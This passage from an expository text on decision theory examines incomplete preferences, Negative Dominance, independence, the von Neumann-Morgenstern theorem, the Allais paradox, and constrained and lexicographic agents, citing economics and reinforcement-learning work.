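Each gamble comes from the one above it by swapping P with A or with B. By the assumption and the *Sure-Thing Principle* (states in which two gambles give the same outcome shouldn't affect how they compare), she is indifferent at each step. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. They differ only in that A and B have changed places in states 1 and 2, so by the Sure-Thing Principle she doesn't mind which of those states gives A and which gives B. By the same reasoning, she is indifferent between the plain gamble and one that gives B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble gives a better outcome than this reversed gamble in both states, so she must prefer it to the plain one.

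The argument's weakest premise is the Sure-Thing Principle, the counterpart of independence for gambles over states. Defenders of Statewise Maximality already have to reject independence, since in this setting it implies stochastic dominance, so they are unlikely to accept the Sure-Thing Principle. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, challenges their view without using that principle. His character Mira collects marbles and matchsticks, values each kind in proportion to its number and is neutral about risk, but can't rank some exchanges between the two. In one gamble, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. The first is worth nothing to her and the second is worth one marble, so she should prefer the second. But she may be unable to rank the results in either state, in which case Statewise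 Maximality doesn't require that preference. Deferentialism, a worked-out theory of this kind that Hare considered and rejected, even permits her to refuse a coin toss that would win her a hundred matchsticks on heads and lose her one on tails. That seems too permissive, because she can rank all the outcomes of a gamble on matchsticks alone.

### Negative Dominance

Someone who takes the sweetened gamble can still accept a weaker principle, Lederman's *Negative Dominance*. It requires that an agent who strictly prefers one lottery to another also strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes need not occur in the same state. Taking the sweetened gamble satisfies the principle, since the patient prefers A+ to A. For an agent with total preferences, the principle forbids only preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better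 than the other's worst, which hardly anyone would defend.

Suppose an agent receives two scores and counts one outcome as better than another only if neither score is lower and at least one is higher. It can choose between (1, 1) for certain and a lottery with an even chance of (3, 0) or (0, 3). The lottery averages (1.5, 1.5), so an agent that goes by averages prefers it. But neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) is comparable with (1, 1). The agent would prefer the lottery to (1, 1) without preferring either of the lottery's possible outcomes to (1, 1), which violates Negative Dominance.

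One might blame the averaging. The average (1.5, 1.5) is also the average of an even chance of (3, 3) and (0, 0), and it doesn't record that in the first lottery a high score always comes with a low one. Lederman therefore allows averaging only when one score is fixed, so that all the uncertainty concerns the other. With two-way independence, this already produces the conflict:

1. An even chance of (3, 1) and (−1, 1) is equivalent to (1, 1), because the second score is fixed and the first averages 1. In the same way, an even chance of (1, 3) and (1, −1) is equivalent to (1, 1).
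2. By independence, an even mixture of these two lotteries is equivalent to (1, 1). It gives each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter.
3. Raise the second score in (−1, 1) to make it (−1, 3), and the first score in (1, −1) to make it (3, −1). By independence, the new lottery is strictly better than (1, 1).
4. Regroup the four outcomes. An even chance of (−1, 3) and (1, 3) is equivalent to (0, 3), and an even chance of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is equivalent to (3, 0). By independence, the whole lottery is equivalent to an even chance of (0, 3) and (3, 0).

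So the even chance of (3, 0) and (0, 3) is strictly better than (1, 1), and Negative Dominance fails.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) extends the conflict from agents that refuse every trade-off to agents that accept some and, in a further result, to agents that are averse to risk in each score. For example, an agent might rank one outcome above another when 3x + y and x + 3y are both higher. It would give up one point of either score for four of the other, but the two sums are 9 and 3 for (3, 0) and 4 and 4 for (1, 1), so it still ranks neither outcome above the other.

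Independence and Negative Dominance can coexist if the agent is cautious enough. Lederman's example is an agent that ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that never falls as the scores rise. One such function assigns 1 to outcomes at least as good as (1, 1) and 0 to everything else. It gives the sure outcome 1 and the lottery 0, so this agent doesn't prefer the lottery. But it also blocks step 1, since an even chance of (3, 1) and (−1, 1) gets only one half. Such an agent has no settled rate for trading a gain in one score against a loss in that score. Most people, by contrast, can judge a gamble on salary alone even when they can't compare two careers.

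### Which principle to give up

An agent with a settled attitude to each score has to drop independence or Negative Dominance, unless it makes its preferences total. Lederman develops a theory that drops independence. If a lottery's possible outcomes are all comparable with one another, the agent treats the lottery as equivalent to its average. Otherwise it relies on stochastic dominance. He proves that this is consistent with Negative Dominance. The theory blocks the argument at step 2, because it treats each half of the mixture as equivalent to (1, 1) but not the mixture itself. This violation of independence is hard to explain. Familiar violations come from people who accept a lower average for more security, and Lederman says he can't see how that would account for this one.

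The theory also needs a more careful definition of dominance. Suppose one lottery gives (2, 2) with probability 0.7 and (0, 0) with probability 0.3, and another gives (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) with equal chances. For each outcome of the second lottery, the first is more likely than the second to give something at least as good, so the first dominates by the usual definition. Yet it has a 0.3 chance of giving (0, 0), which is worse than every outcome of the second. Lederman takes the problem from Jeffrey Russell and repairs the definition by matching equal portions of probability in the two lotteries. Each portion of the dominant lottery must give an outcome at least as good as its match in the other. The sweetened gamble still dominates the plain one, since A+ pairs with A and B+ with B.

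Francis and Gustafsson drop Negative Dominance instead. They compare a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation to a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably take the sure offer, even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible packages. They argue that insisting she must prefer it to one of them means caring about overall rankings for their own sake, over and above what makes the packages good.

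The example is persuasive, but averaging also has less appealing consequences. In a case adapted from Lederman, a lottery gives (0, 0) with probability 0.52, and (9, −3) and (−3, 9) with probability 0.24 each. Each coordinate averages 1.44, so an agent that goes by averages chooses the lottery over a sure (1, 1). The agent then has a 52% chance of getting something strictly worse than (1, 1), and no chance of getting anything it prefers to (1, 1).

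How strange this looks depends on what the gap is. If the agent's weights for the two scores are just vague, each precise version gives the first score some weight w between 0 and 1 and the second score 1 − w. Then (3, 0) is worth 3w, (0, 3) is worth 3(1 − w) and (1, 1) is worth 1. At least one of the first two is always worth 1.5 or more, so on every precise weighting the lottery offers a chance of something better than (1, 1), though which outcome that is depends on the weighting. Someone with this view has little reason to keep Negative Dominance. If there are no weights to make precise, Lederman's objection still applies. Mira has no preference when she can choose freely among the three outcomes, so it would be odd if she had a clear one once a coin chose between two of them.

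The same disagreement bears on whether an agent with gaps has a reason to fill them. *Why Not Subagents?* compares such an agent to two people who share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new topping. Suppose their pizza is worth (1, 1) to them and the next offer is equally likely to be worth (3, 0) or (0, 3). Whichever offer comes, one of them will veto it. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects 1.5 instead of 1, so both would sign. An agent that compares options by these averages would bind itself in the same way and then make trades between options it doesn't rank. An agent that satisfies Negative Dominance wouldn't prefer the deal, since it prefers neither possible result to what it has. The diners have a clear reason to sign because each has total preferences, but a single agent with a gap needn't contain two such parties.

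### The argument for giving up the gaps

In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (earlier titled *Share the Sugar*), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) keep Negative Dominance and use it to argue against incompleteness. Their argument concerns which outcomes are better, for a person or overall. Suppose neither treatment A nor treatment B is better for a patient, but they aren't equally good either, and a planner must choose between two lotteries for two patients.

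| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Split | first patient gets A, second gets B | first patient gets B, second gets A |
| Match | first patient gets A+, second gets A | both get B |

The second patient has equal chances of A and B under either lottery. The first patient has equal chances of A and B under Split, and of A+ and B under Match. According to a principle called *Personal Good*, a lottery is better overall if it gives some people stochastically better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, without changing anyone's chance of existing. The principle therefore favours Match.

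Negative Dominance implies that Match isn't better. If both patients got A, the outcome would differ from each outcome of Split only in that one patient got A instead of B, and A and B are incomparable for that patient. Tarsney and colleagues assume that this makes the whole outcomes incomparable, and that a small enough improvement for the first patient doesn't change this. The outcome in which both get B is incomparable with both outcomes of Split for the same reason. One might object that A+ and A together are better than A and B, because they are better for the first patient and not worse for the second. But with three people in place of the three states, that reasoning leads to the cycle among A+, B and A described above.

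A planner who accepts the other assumptions must give up Negative Dominance, Personal Good or the gap. Tarsney and colleagues use their result to argue against the gap. They think that anyone determined to keep it would most naturally reject Negative Dominance, especially if they see gaps as a kind of vagueness. They report that Ralf Bader, who discovered the puzzle independently, would reject Personal Good. Egalitarians have their own reason to reject it. If one coin toss gives both people 1 or both people 0, and another gives 1.01 to one of them and 0 to the other, Personal Good ranks the second higher, although the first guarantees equality.

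The two principles conflict even without gaps if populations can be arbitrarily large. Take groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on possible people. With probability (1/3)(2/3)ᵏ⁻¹, exactly the first k groups exist, and everyone in the last of them has a life worth −1, while everyone in the earlier ones has a life worth +1. Each possible person, if they exist, has two chances in three of a good life, but the total is certain to be −1. Reversing all the signs gives a second lottery, in which each has only one chance in three of a good life, but the total is certain to be +1. Under Personal Good, the first lottery is preferable, which is incompatible with Negative Dominance if more total welfare is better. At least one of the principles is therefore false unless restricted, which makes giving one up to save the gaps easier to justify.

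These arguments concern gaps between sure outcomes. When the outcomes are fully ranked, as with *worst*, *middle* and *best*, stochastic dominance leaves gaps only between lotteries, and it satisfies both Negative Dominance and independence. Tarsney and colleagues do give an argument that a total ranking of outcomes implies a total ranking of lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. It replaces each possible outcome with an equally good one involving different people, then moves all these people into a single state, so that comparing two lotteries reduces to comparing two outcomes. The argument relies on Personal Good and on the assumption that any sufficiently large group of people could realise a given amount of value. Both are claims about what is good overall, so they give a single agent no reason to fill the gaps in how it weighs its own risks.

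## From a total preorder to expected utility

An agent whose preferences form a total preorder can rank any two lotteries, including mixtures. But how it ranks two lotteries need not affect how it ranks mixtures that contain them, because any rule that scores each lottery with a real number produces a total preorder, however it scores mixtures.

The earlier rule, which ranks lotteries by their most probable outcome (or the lower-ranked one, in a tie), places A = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) above B = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). If the agent instead gets *worst* with probability 0.25 and otherwise runs A or B, the two mixtures are (0.4, 0.225, 0.375) and (0.325, 0.45, 0.225). The most probable outcome is *worst* in the mixture with A and *middle* in the mixture with B, so the agent prefers the mixture with B. Adding the same chance of *worst* to both lotteries has reversed the agent's preference.

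### Independence and the break-even condition

Expected utility requires the ranking of mixtures to follow the ranking of their parts. Let L, M and N be lotteries, and let p be a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

- *One-way independence*: if L ≽ M, then pL + (1-p)N ≽ pM + (1-p)N.
- *Two-way independence*: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1-p)N ≽ pM + (1-p)N.
- *Break-even condition*: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then M is equivalent to some mixture of L and N, where the mixture may give either of them probability 1.

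Colaço Carr and colleagues call these conditions consistency, convexity and interpolation. Their convexity differs from the condition of that name in the experiment with the two shapes. Economists usually call the two-way condition "independence" and the break-even condition "continuity", but "continuity" has other meanings too. In *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, Uyanik and Khan (2022) distinguish conditions that depend on which options are close to one another from conditions that concern only what happens as the probability in a mixture varies. The break-even condition is of the second kind, so it doesn't require a definition of closeness between outcomes.

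Under one-way independence, mixing can turn a strict preference into indifference but can't reverse it. Two-way independence rules out both. If L ≻ M and the two mixtures were equivalent, two-way independence would give M ≽ L, which contradicts L ≻ M.

It follows that a larger chance of a better prize is strictly better. For example, a 0.7 chance of *best* is better than a 0.6 chance if the agent otherwise gets *worst*. Both lotteries give *best* with probability 0.6 and *worst* with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.1 goes to *best* in the first lottery and *worst* in the second, so by two-way independence, the first is strictly better. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* assumes only one-way independence, which it calls substitutability, and lists the preference for larger chances as a separate axiom called monotonicity.

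Getting from a total preorder to expected utility requires the extra axiom. Suppose the only possible outcomes are *best* and *worst*, and an agent cares only whether *best* is certain, possible or impossible. Its preferences are a total preorder that satisfies one-way independence and the break-even condition, yet it finds a 0.01 chance of *best* as good as a 0.99 chance. No expected utility function represents these preferences.

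### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

For a finite set of outcomes, the theorem states that a relation ≽ on lotteries is a total preorder satisfying two-way independence and the break-even condition if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome x a real number u(x), such that for all lotteries L and M

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x).

Here L(x) is the probability of x under L, and each sum runs over all outcomes. The function u is *unique up to positive affine transformation*, meaning that another function v represents the same preferences in the same way exactly when v(x) = a·u(x) + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

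One direction is easy to check. If an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the expected utility of pL + (1-p)N is p times that of L plus (1-p) times that of N. When we compare this with the same mixture of M and N, the N terms cancel, leaving only the comparison between L and M. The break-even condition holds because the mixture's expected utility moves steadily from N's to L's as p rises from 0 to 1.

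The other direction is more surprising. As the textbook remarks, preferences can seem too many-sided for a single number to capture.

The proof constructs the utilities. With *worst*, *middle* and *best* it takes four steps:

1. Give *best* the utility 1 and *worst* the utility 0.
2. By the break-even condition, *middle* is equivalent to some gamble with chance x of *best* and chance 1 − x of *worst*. There is only one such x, because a larger chance of *best* is strictly better. Let x be the utility of *middle*.
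3. In any lottery, replace *middle* with this gamble. By two-way independence, the new lottery is equivalent to the old one. A's 0.3 chance of *middle* turns into an extra 0.3x chance of *best*, so A is equivalent to a gamble with a 0.5 + 0.3x chance of *best* and otherwise *worst*. B is equivalent to one with a 0.3 + 0.6x chance.
4. The agent prefers whichever gamble has the larger chance of *best*.

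The chance of *best* in step 3 is the lottery's expected utility. The next table gives it for two values of x and includes C = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5).

| Utility of *middle* | A: 0.5 + 0.3x | B: 0.3 + 0.6x | C: 0.5 + 0.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| x = 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

An agent with x = 0.5 prefers A to B, but an agent with x = 0.8 prefers B to A. An agent is indifferent between the two only if x = 2/3. C ranks first in both rows, as stochastic dominance requires. The value of x determines the agent's preference between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over these outcomes. Each additional outcome requires one more number. For example, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) builds the utilities for four outcomes from two break-even chances.

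An interviewer could find x by asking the agent to choose between *middle* and a 0.5 chance of *best*, then trying 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and halving the range each time. The textbook proves that totality, transitivity and monotonicity imply a threshold even without the break-even condition. The agent prefers *middle* when the chance of *best* is below the threshold and the gamble when it is above. The break-even condition adds that the two are equivalent at the threshold.

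The same questions yield a utility function for money. The textbook's cautious agent, with $0 at utility 0 and $1 million at utility 1, prefers $300,000 to an even chance of the million, but prefers the even chance to $275,000. It would give up a certain $500,000 for a chance at the million only if that chance were above 73%. It would also pay $1,000 to remove a 0.03% chance of losing its million. The expected loss is only $300, so an insurer that charges $600 leaves both parties better off.

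The theorem doesn't require people to be risk-averse, or the utility function to have any particular shape. Another of the textbook's characters, Chris, has $29 and badly wants a $30 toy. He would happily bet on a fair coin flip to win $1 or lose $9, since losing would still leave him the $20 he needs for his second choice.

### A constraint on averages

Many reasonable-looking goals are total preorders but cannot be represented by expected utility. The table lists the agent that distinguishes only certain, possible and impossible prizes, and three relations explained on the following pages. In the last column, a "score" is any formula that assigns each lottery a real number so that the numbers reproduce the whole ranking.

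| Relation | One-way independence | Two-way independence | Break-even | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, possible or impossible | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Constraint on an average | no | no | no | yes |
| Tie-breaking | yes | yes | no | not in general |
| Unacceptable risk | yes | no | no | yes |

An agent with a constrained goal tries to do as well as it can on one measure while staying within a limit on another. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári suggests that practical problems are more often than not easiest to state with several objectives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget.

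Suppose each outcome has two scores. The agent maximises the average of the first, provided that the average of the second is at least 0. Lotteries that break this limit are infeasible, and the agent ranks them all equally, below every feasible lottery.

| Lottery | Average first score | Average second score | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for certain | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (3, −1) for certain | 3 | −1 | no |
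| (1, 0) or (0, 1), even chances | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| (3, −1) or (0, 1), even chances | 1.5 | 0 | yes |

The agent prefers (1, 0) to (3, −1) because (3, −1) is infeasible. Mixing each equally with (0, 1) reverses the preference, so even one-way independence fails. The surplus in (0, 1) offsets the deficit in (3, −1), which makes that mixture feasible, and it has the higher first score.

The break-even condition fails too. An even chance of (3, −1) and (0, 1) is better than (1, 0), which is better than (3, −1) for certain, but no mixture of the best and worst of these three lotteries is exactly as good as (1, 0). The best lottery averages zero surplus, so adding any further chance of (3, −1) makes the mixture infeasible and puts it at the bottom of the ranking. Without that addition, the mixture is just the best lottery, which averages 1.5 and is better than (1, 0). Bowling and colleagues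 use the same kind of example to argue that constrained goals violate both conditions.

This agent can also gain by randomising. The best sure outcome it can accept is (1, 0), but an even chance of (3, −1) and (0, 1) averages (1.5, 0). An agent that maximises expected utility never gains by randomising among outcomes it could have for certain, because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged.

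Whether these preferences are reasonable depends on what the average represents. A factory with a yearly emissions limit can offset a dirty day with a clean one because both days happen, but in a single gamble only one of the two outcomes happens. Suppose the coin has landed on (3, −1) and the agent may still switch to (1, 0). The agent ranks (1, 0) above (3, −1) as sure outcomes, so it should switch. But planning to switch is equivalent to taking an even chance of (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the start, which the agent ranks below the original gamble. To keep to its original plan, it has to count a surplus from an outcome that didn't occur.

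### Tie-breaking

An agent can also rank lotteries by their average first score and compare their average second scores only when the first averages are equal. Colaço Carr and colleagues call this a tie-breaking criterion. It is also called a *lexicographic* ranking, because dictionaries order words by the first letter in which they differ.

Two-way independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third one multiplies the difference between their averages on each score by p. The difference keeps its sign, and a difference of zero stays zero, so the mixtures are ranked in the same order as the original lotteries.

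A break-even point need not exist. The agent prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 0). If a mixture of (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives (1, 1) any probability below 1, its first average is below 1, so it is worse than (1, 0), however high its second average. At probability 1 the mixture is (1, 1) itself, which is better than (1, 0), so no mixture is equivalent to (1, 0).

No function can give these lotteries real-number scores that match the preference order. For each chance r between 0 and 1, consider one lottery that gives (1, 1) with probability r and another that gives (1, 0) with probability r, both giving (0, 0) otherwise. Both have a first average of r, but the first lottery is better because its second average is higher. Their scores would therefore be the endpoints of an interval. The intervals for different values of r couldn't overlap, since a lottery with a higher r is always better.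 Each interval would contain a fraction, so every r could be matched with a different fraction. This is impossible because the fractions can be listed in a sequence and the real numbers between 0 and 1 can't.

Economists long assumed that numbers could represent any complete ranking of this sort. According to Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn, cited by Uyanik and Khan, Herman Wold seems to have been the first to see, in 1943–44, that such a representation requires further assumptions.

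Hausner published a theorem in 1954 that applies even without the break-even condition. If an agent's preferences form a total preorder and satisfy two-way independence, the agent compares lotteries by lists of expected utilities, in dictionary order. One utility is enough if the break-even condition also holds, while the agent that breaks ties needs two. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends Hausner's theorem to sequences of decisions.

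The scores in such a list are less firmly fixed than ordinary utilities. For instance, adding five times the first score to the second leaves the preferences unchanged, because the second score matters only when two lotteries have the same average first score, and then the change adds the same amount to both.

### An unacceptable risk

Colaço Carr and colleagues describe an agent for which some event is an unacceptable risk. If the event has probability 0 under a lottery L, the agent scores L by its expected utility. If the event has probability q > 0, the score is β·e^q, where the constant β is lower than the utility of every outcome.

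Let the event be *worst*, let β be −1, and give *worst*, *middle* and *best* the utilities 0, 0.5 and 1. Every lottery with no chance of *worst* then scores at least 0.5, and every lottery with some chance of it scores below −1. A has a 0.2 chance of *worst* and scores about −1.22. B and C each have a 0.1 chance and score about −1.11. When a lottery has some chance of *worst*, its score depends only on that chance, so the agent considers B and C equivalent, although C gives a 0.5 chance of *best* and B only 0.3.

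One-way independence holds because mixing can't make the less risky of two lotteries the riskier one. Two-way independence fails because mixing can turn a strict preference into indifference. The agent strictly prefers *best* to *middle*, but equal mixtures of each with *worst* both carry a risk of 0.5 and score about −1.65. There is also no break-even point, because any mixture of *best* and *worst* that carries some risk is worse than *middle*, and *best* for certain is better.

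In their example, Colaço Carr and colleagues let β be any number lower than all the utilities, but when they argue for one-way independence they assume that the worse of two lotteries is always at least as risky as the better one, which requires β to be negative. If β is positive, β·e^q rises with q, so among risky lotteries the agent prefers more risk. Suppose β is 1 and *middle* has utility 2. The agent prefers *middle* for certain, which scores 2, to a lottery with a 0.1 chance of *worst* and otherwise *middle*, which scores about 1.11. If each is mixed equally with *worst*, the risks are 0.5 and 0.55 and the scores are about 1.65 and 1.73, so the preference reverses. If β is 0, one-way independence survives, but all risky lotteries tie. The example works as described if β is negative, and the proof at one point has −β where the definition has β, so perhaps the intended formula had a minus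 sign and a positive constant.

Shakerinava and colleagues model an infinitely bad outcome while keeping two-way independence. Their agent compares lotteries by the probability of avoiding that outcome and, if those probabilities are equal, by what the lotteries offer when it doesn't occur. If the outcome is *worst*, B and C are equally likely to avoid it, so the agent prefers C, which gives a higher probability of *best*. Because the second comparison only breaks ties, this rule also lacks a break-even point.

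They compare it with two other ways of handling danger, using an agent that wants a short path past an unsafe region. The agent cuts through part of the region if it adds a fixed penalty for risk to the path's length, or if it only has to keep the risk below a positive limit. If it puts safety first, it goes around the region. They concede that such strict priorities suit only goals that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

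The break-even condition is easy to defend in everyday cases. People accept a slightly larger chance of dying to drive to a better restaurant. Someone who compared options on safety first would refuse, and would hardly ever consider the food, since two trips rarely carry exactly the same risk. A designer may still want this ranking for a machine that could cause a disaster. But if every action carries a slightly different risk, the machine will choose on risk alone, however tiny the differences.

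### The case for independence, and Allais's choices against it

In the usual argument for independence, a mixture is a coin toss followed by a lottery. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ask the reader to suppose that the coin has landed but nobody has looked at it. On heads the agent gets N whatever it chose, and on tails it gets L or M, depending on its choice. Its choice matters only if the coin landed on tails, and in that case it prefers L, so it should choose the mixture with L. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers the mixture with L to the mixture with M should prefer L to M.

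Bowling and colleagues make the same point with food. If somebody prefers an apple to a banana, she should prefer a coin that yields an apple or chocolate to an equally weighted coin that yields a banana or chocolate. It doesn't matter whether chocolate goes better with the banana, because the coin never gives her both.

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate independence. The textbook's version uses prizes of $1 million and $2.5 million. Its structure is clear if the prize depends on one ticket drawn at random from a hundred numbered tickets.

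| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, safer | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Choice 1, riskier | $0 | $2.5m | $1m |
| Choice 2, safer | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Choice 2, riskier | $0 | $2.5m | $0 |

Many people take the safer option in choice 1 and the riskier option in choice 2, but no utility function fits both. If $0 has utility 0, and s and t are the utilities of $1 million and $2.5 million, then preferring the safer option in choice 1 means that s > 0.10t + 0.89s, or 0.11s > 0.10t. Preferring the riskier option in choice 2 means the opposite, that 0.10t > 0.11s. This contradiction arises whatever the shape of the utility function, so a general dislike of gambling with money, like that of the cautious agent above, doesn't explain the pattern.

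If preferences are total, the two choices conflict with independence even when it is weakened from two-way to one-way. Let L be a sure $1 million, and let M give $2.5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. In each choice, the safer option mixes L with a common outcome, and the riskier option mixes M with the same outcome in the same proportions. That outcome is $1 million in choice 1 and nothing in choice 2. Totality requires that L ≽ M or M ≽ L, and either way one-way independence contradicts one of the two choices.

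One reply is that the table shows these choices to be a mistake. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so the chooser's decision matters only if one of the first eleven tickets is drawn. For those tickets, the two choices are identical. If she disregards what she can't affect, she will choose the same way both times.

People do make such mistakes. The textbook reports an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and another offered a one in three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain programme. Only 22% chose it when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one in three chance that nobody would die. Hardly anyone concludes from this that a rational preference may depend on the wording.

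The reply is strong against someone who changes one of her answers after seeing the table, but weaker against someone who keeps both. Someone who keeps both may say that drawing ticket 1 would be far worse in the riskier option of choice 1, where she would have given up a certain million, than in choice 2, where she would probably have won nothing anyway. If she includes that regret in the description of the outcome, the two zeros in the ticket 1 column are different outcomes and her choices fit expected utility. Or she may hold that rational agents can care about the whole spread of a lottery, in which case she rejects independence.

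Observing how people choose won't settle this dispute, just as it couldn't show whether cyclic preferences are rational. Allais's choices are evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, a long series of experiments since the mid-1960s has challenged it further. Some philosophers also consider the choices reasonable. The encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the claim that the theory covers all rational preferences.

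*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites Allais's choices to support the claim that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals, but this is true only of some kinds of caution. An agent for which each extra dollar adds less utility avoids many gambles and still satisfies independence. But an agent violates independence if it penalises spread itself, for example by scoring a lottery as its mean minus its variance. This agent prefers 0.3 for certain, which scores 0.3, to an even chance of 0 and 1, which scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If each option is mixed equally with a sure 1, the first scores about 0.53 and the second about 0.56, so the preference reverses.

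### What the utility numbers mean

If an agent accepts all the conditions, the uniqueness clause determines how much we can infer from its utilities. Suppose *middle* is equivalent to a 0.8 chance of *best*, so the three outcomes have utilities 0, 0.8 and 1. Multiplying by 50 and subtracting 10 gives −10, 30 and 40, which rank all lotteries the same way.

So the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and a negative utility doesn't mark an outcome as bad. The ratio of one utility to another is also arbitrary. *Best* has 1.25 times the utility of *middle* on one scale and about 1.33 times on the other. The textbook recommends whatever scale is convenient. A range from 0 to 100 helps avoid confusing utilities with probabilities, and negative numbers suit outcomes that have costs.

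Ratios of differences do carry information about the agent's preferences. The step from *worst* to *middle* is four times the step from *middle* to *best* on both scales, since 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 40/10 = 4. Changing the zero point doesn't affect differences, and changing the unit multiplies them all by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The ratio 4 is also the odds of *best* to *worst* (0.8 to 0.2) at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and *middle*.

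Bowling and colleagues show how to state any such comparison without numbers. Take four lotteries K, L, M and N, with K ≽ L and M ≽ N. The agent prefers K to L by α times as much as it prefers M to N exactly when

(1/(1+α))K + (α/(1+α))N ∼ (1/(1+α))L + (α/(1+α))M.

When α is 1, the agent is indifferent between an even chance of K or N and an even chance of L or M. Replacing L with K then gains exactly as much as replacing M with N loses.

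A non-affine transformation of the outcomes' utilities changes the preferences, even if it keeps the outcomes in the same order. Squaring the utilities 0, 0.8 and 1, for example, gives 0, 0.64 and 1. Because 0.64 is below 2/3, A now ranks above B, by 0.692 to 0.684, whereas B ranked higher before. Squaring the expected utilities of whole lotteries does not change the preferences. A's 0.74 and B's 0.78 become about 0.55 and 0.61, so B still ranks higher. The squared values still represent the preferences over lotteries, but they are no longer averages of numbers attached to the outcomes. The uniqueness clause applies only to utilities that represent preferences by averaging.

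Preferences over lotteries can't establish how strongly the agent feels about each step, so the ratio of 4 shouldn't be read as a measure of that. One person may accept *middle* in place of a 0.8 chance of *best* because it gives her nearly everything she wants. Another may accept it because he dislikes risk, even though he thinks *middle* is only half as good as *best*. If their other preferences also match, the theorem gives both the same utilities. Utilities don't show how strongly one person feels compared with another either. Each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit, so two people with identical utilities may care about *best* to very different degrees.

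## Preorders represented by sets of utility functions

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies only to total preorders. If an agent can't compare some lotteries, the expected value of a single utility function can't represent its preferences, because any two numbers can be compared. Assigning two incomparable lotteries the same expected utility would make them equivalent. Some economists therefore keep a single function but don't require it to represent the preferences fully, while others use several functions.

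### Aumann's one-way utility

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept a single function. An *Aumann utility*, as Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls it, satisfies two conditions:

- If L ≻ M, then L has a higher expected utility than M.
- If L ∼ M, then L and M have the same expected utility.

The converses may fail. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries over *worst*, *middle* and *best* by stochastic dominance. It prefers C = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) to both A = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and B = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), but A and B are incomparable. Giving the outcomes utilities 0, x and 1 yields an Aumann utility for any x strictly between 0 and 1. A has a higher expected utility than B when x is 0.5, but a lower one when x is 0.8. The agent prefers neither A nor B to the other, so we can't recover its preferences from either utility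 function alone.

Choosing the lottery with the highest expected Aumann utility from a menu always gives a maximal lottery, because any lottery the agent strictly preferred to it would have a higher expected utility. But this method can miss other maximal lotteries. Suppose the menu contains A, B and H = (0.16, 0.46, 0.38). The three are incomparable under dominance, so all of them are maximal. An even mixture of A and B is (0.15, 0.45, 0.40), which dominates H, so every Aumann utility gives the mixture a higher expected utility than H. Since the mixture's expected utility is the average of A's and B's, at least one of A and B also has a higher expected utility than H, and this method never chooses H.

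Evren treats this as a stricter standard of choice, which excludes a lottery if some mixture of the available ones is strictly better. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between A and B, the mixture is also available, so H isn't maximal anyway. The stricter standard therefore adds a restriction only for agents that can't randomise, and it isn't obvious why they should accept it.

Some preorders have no Aumann utility. Aumann used a weak form of continuity: if mixing any amount of L into M, however small, gives a lottery strictly better than N, then N is not strictly better than M. The earlier agent, which compares average first scores and breaks ties with the second score, violates this condition because it ranks any positive chance of (1, 0), with (0, 0) otherwise, above (0, 1), but ranks (0, 1) above (0, 0).

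Aumann (1964) corrected the article, reporting that its Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under either of two stronger continuity conditions. Theorem C needed a corresponding change. *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* appeared in 2019.

### Agreement among several functions

A *multi-utility representation* is a set of utility functions such that L ≽ M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. It can represent preorders in which some lotteries are incomparable. According to McCarthy and colleagues, von Neumann and Morgenstern envisaged such representations but didn't develop them.

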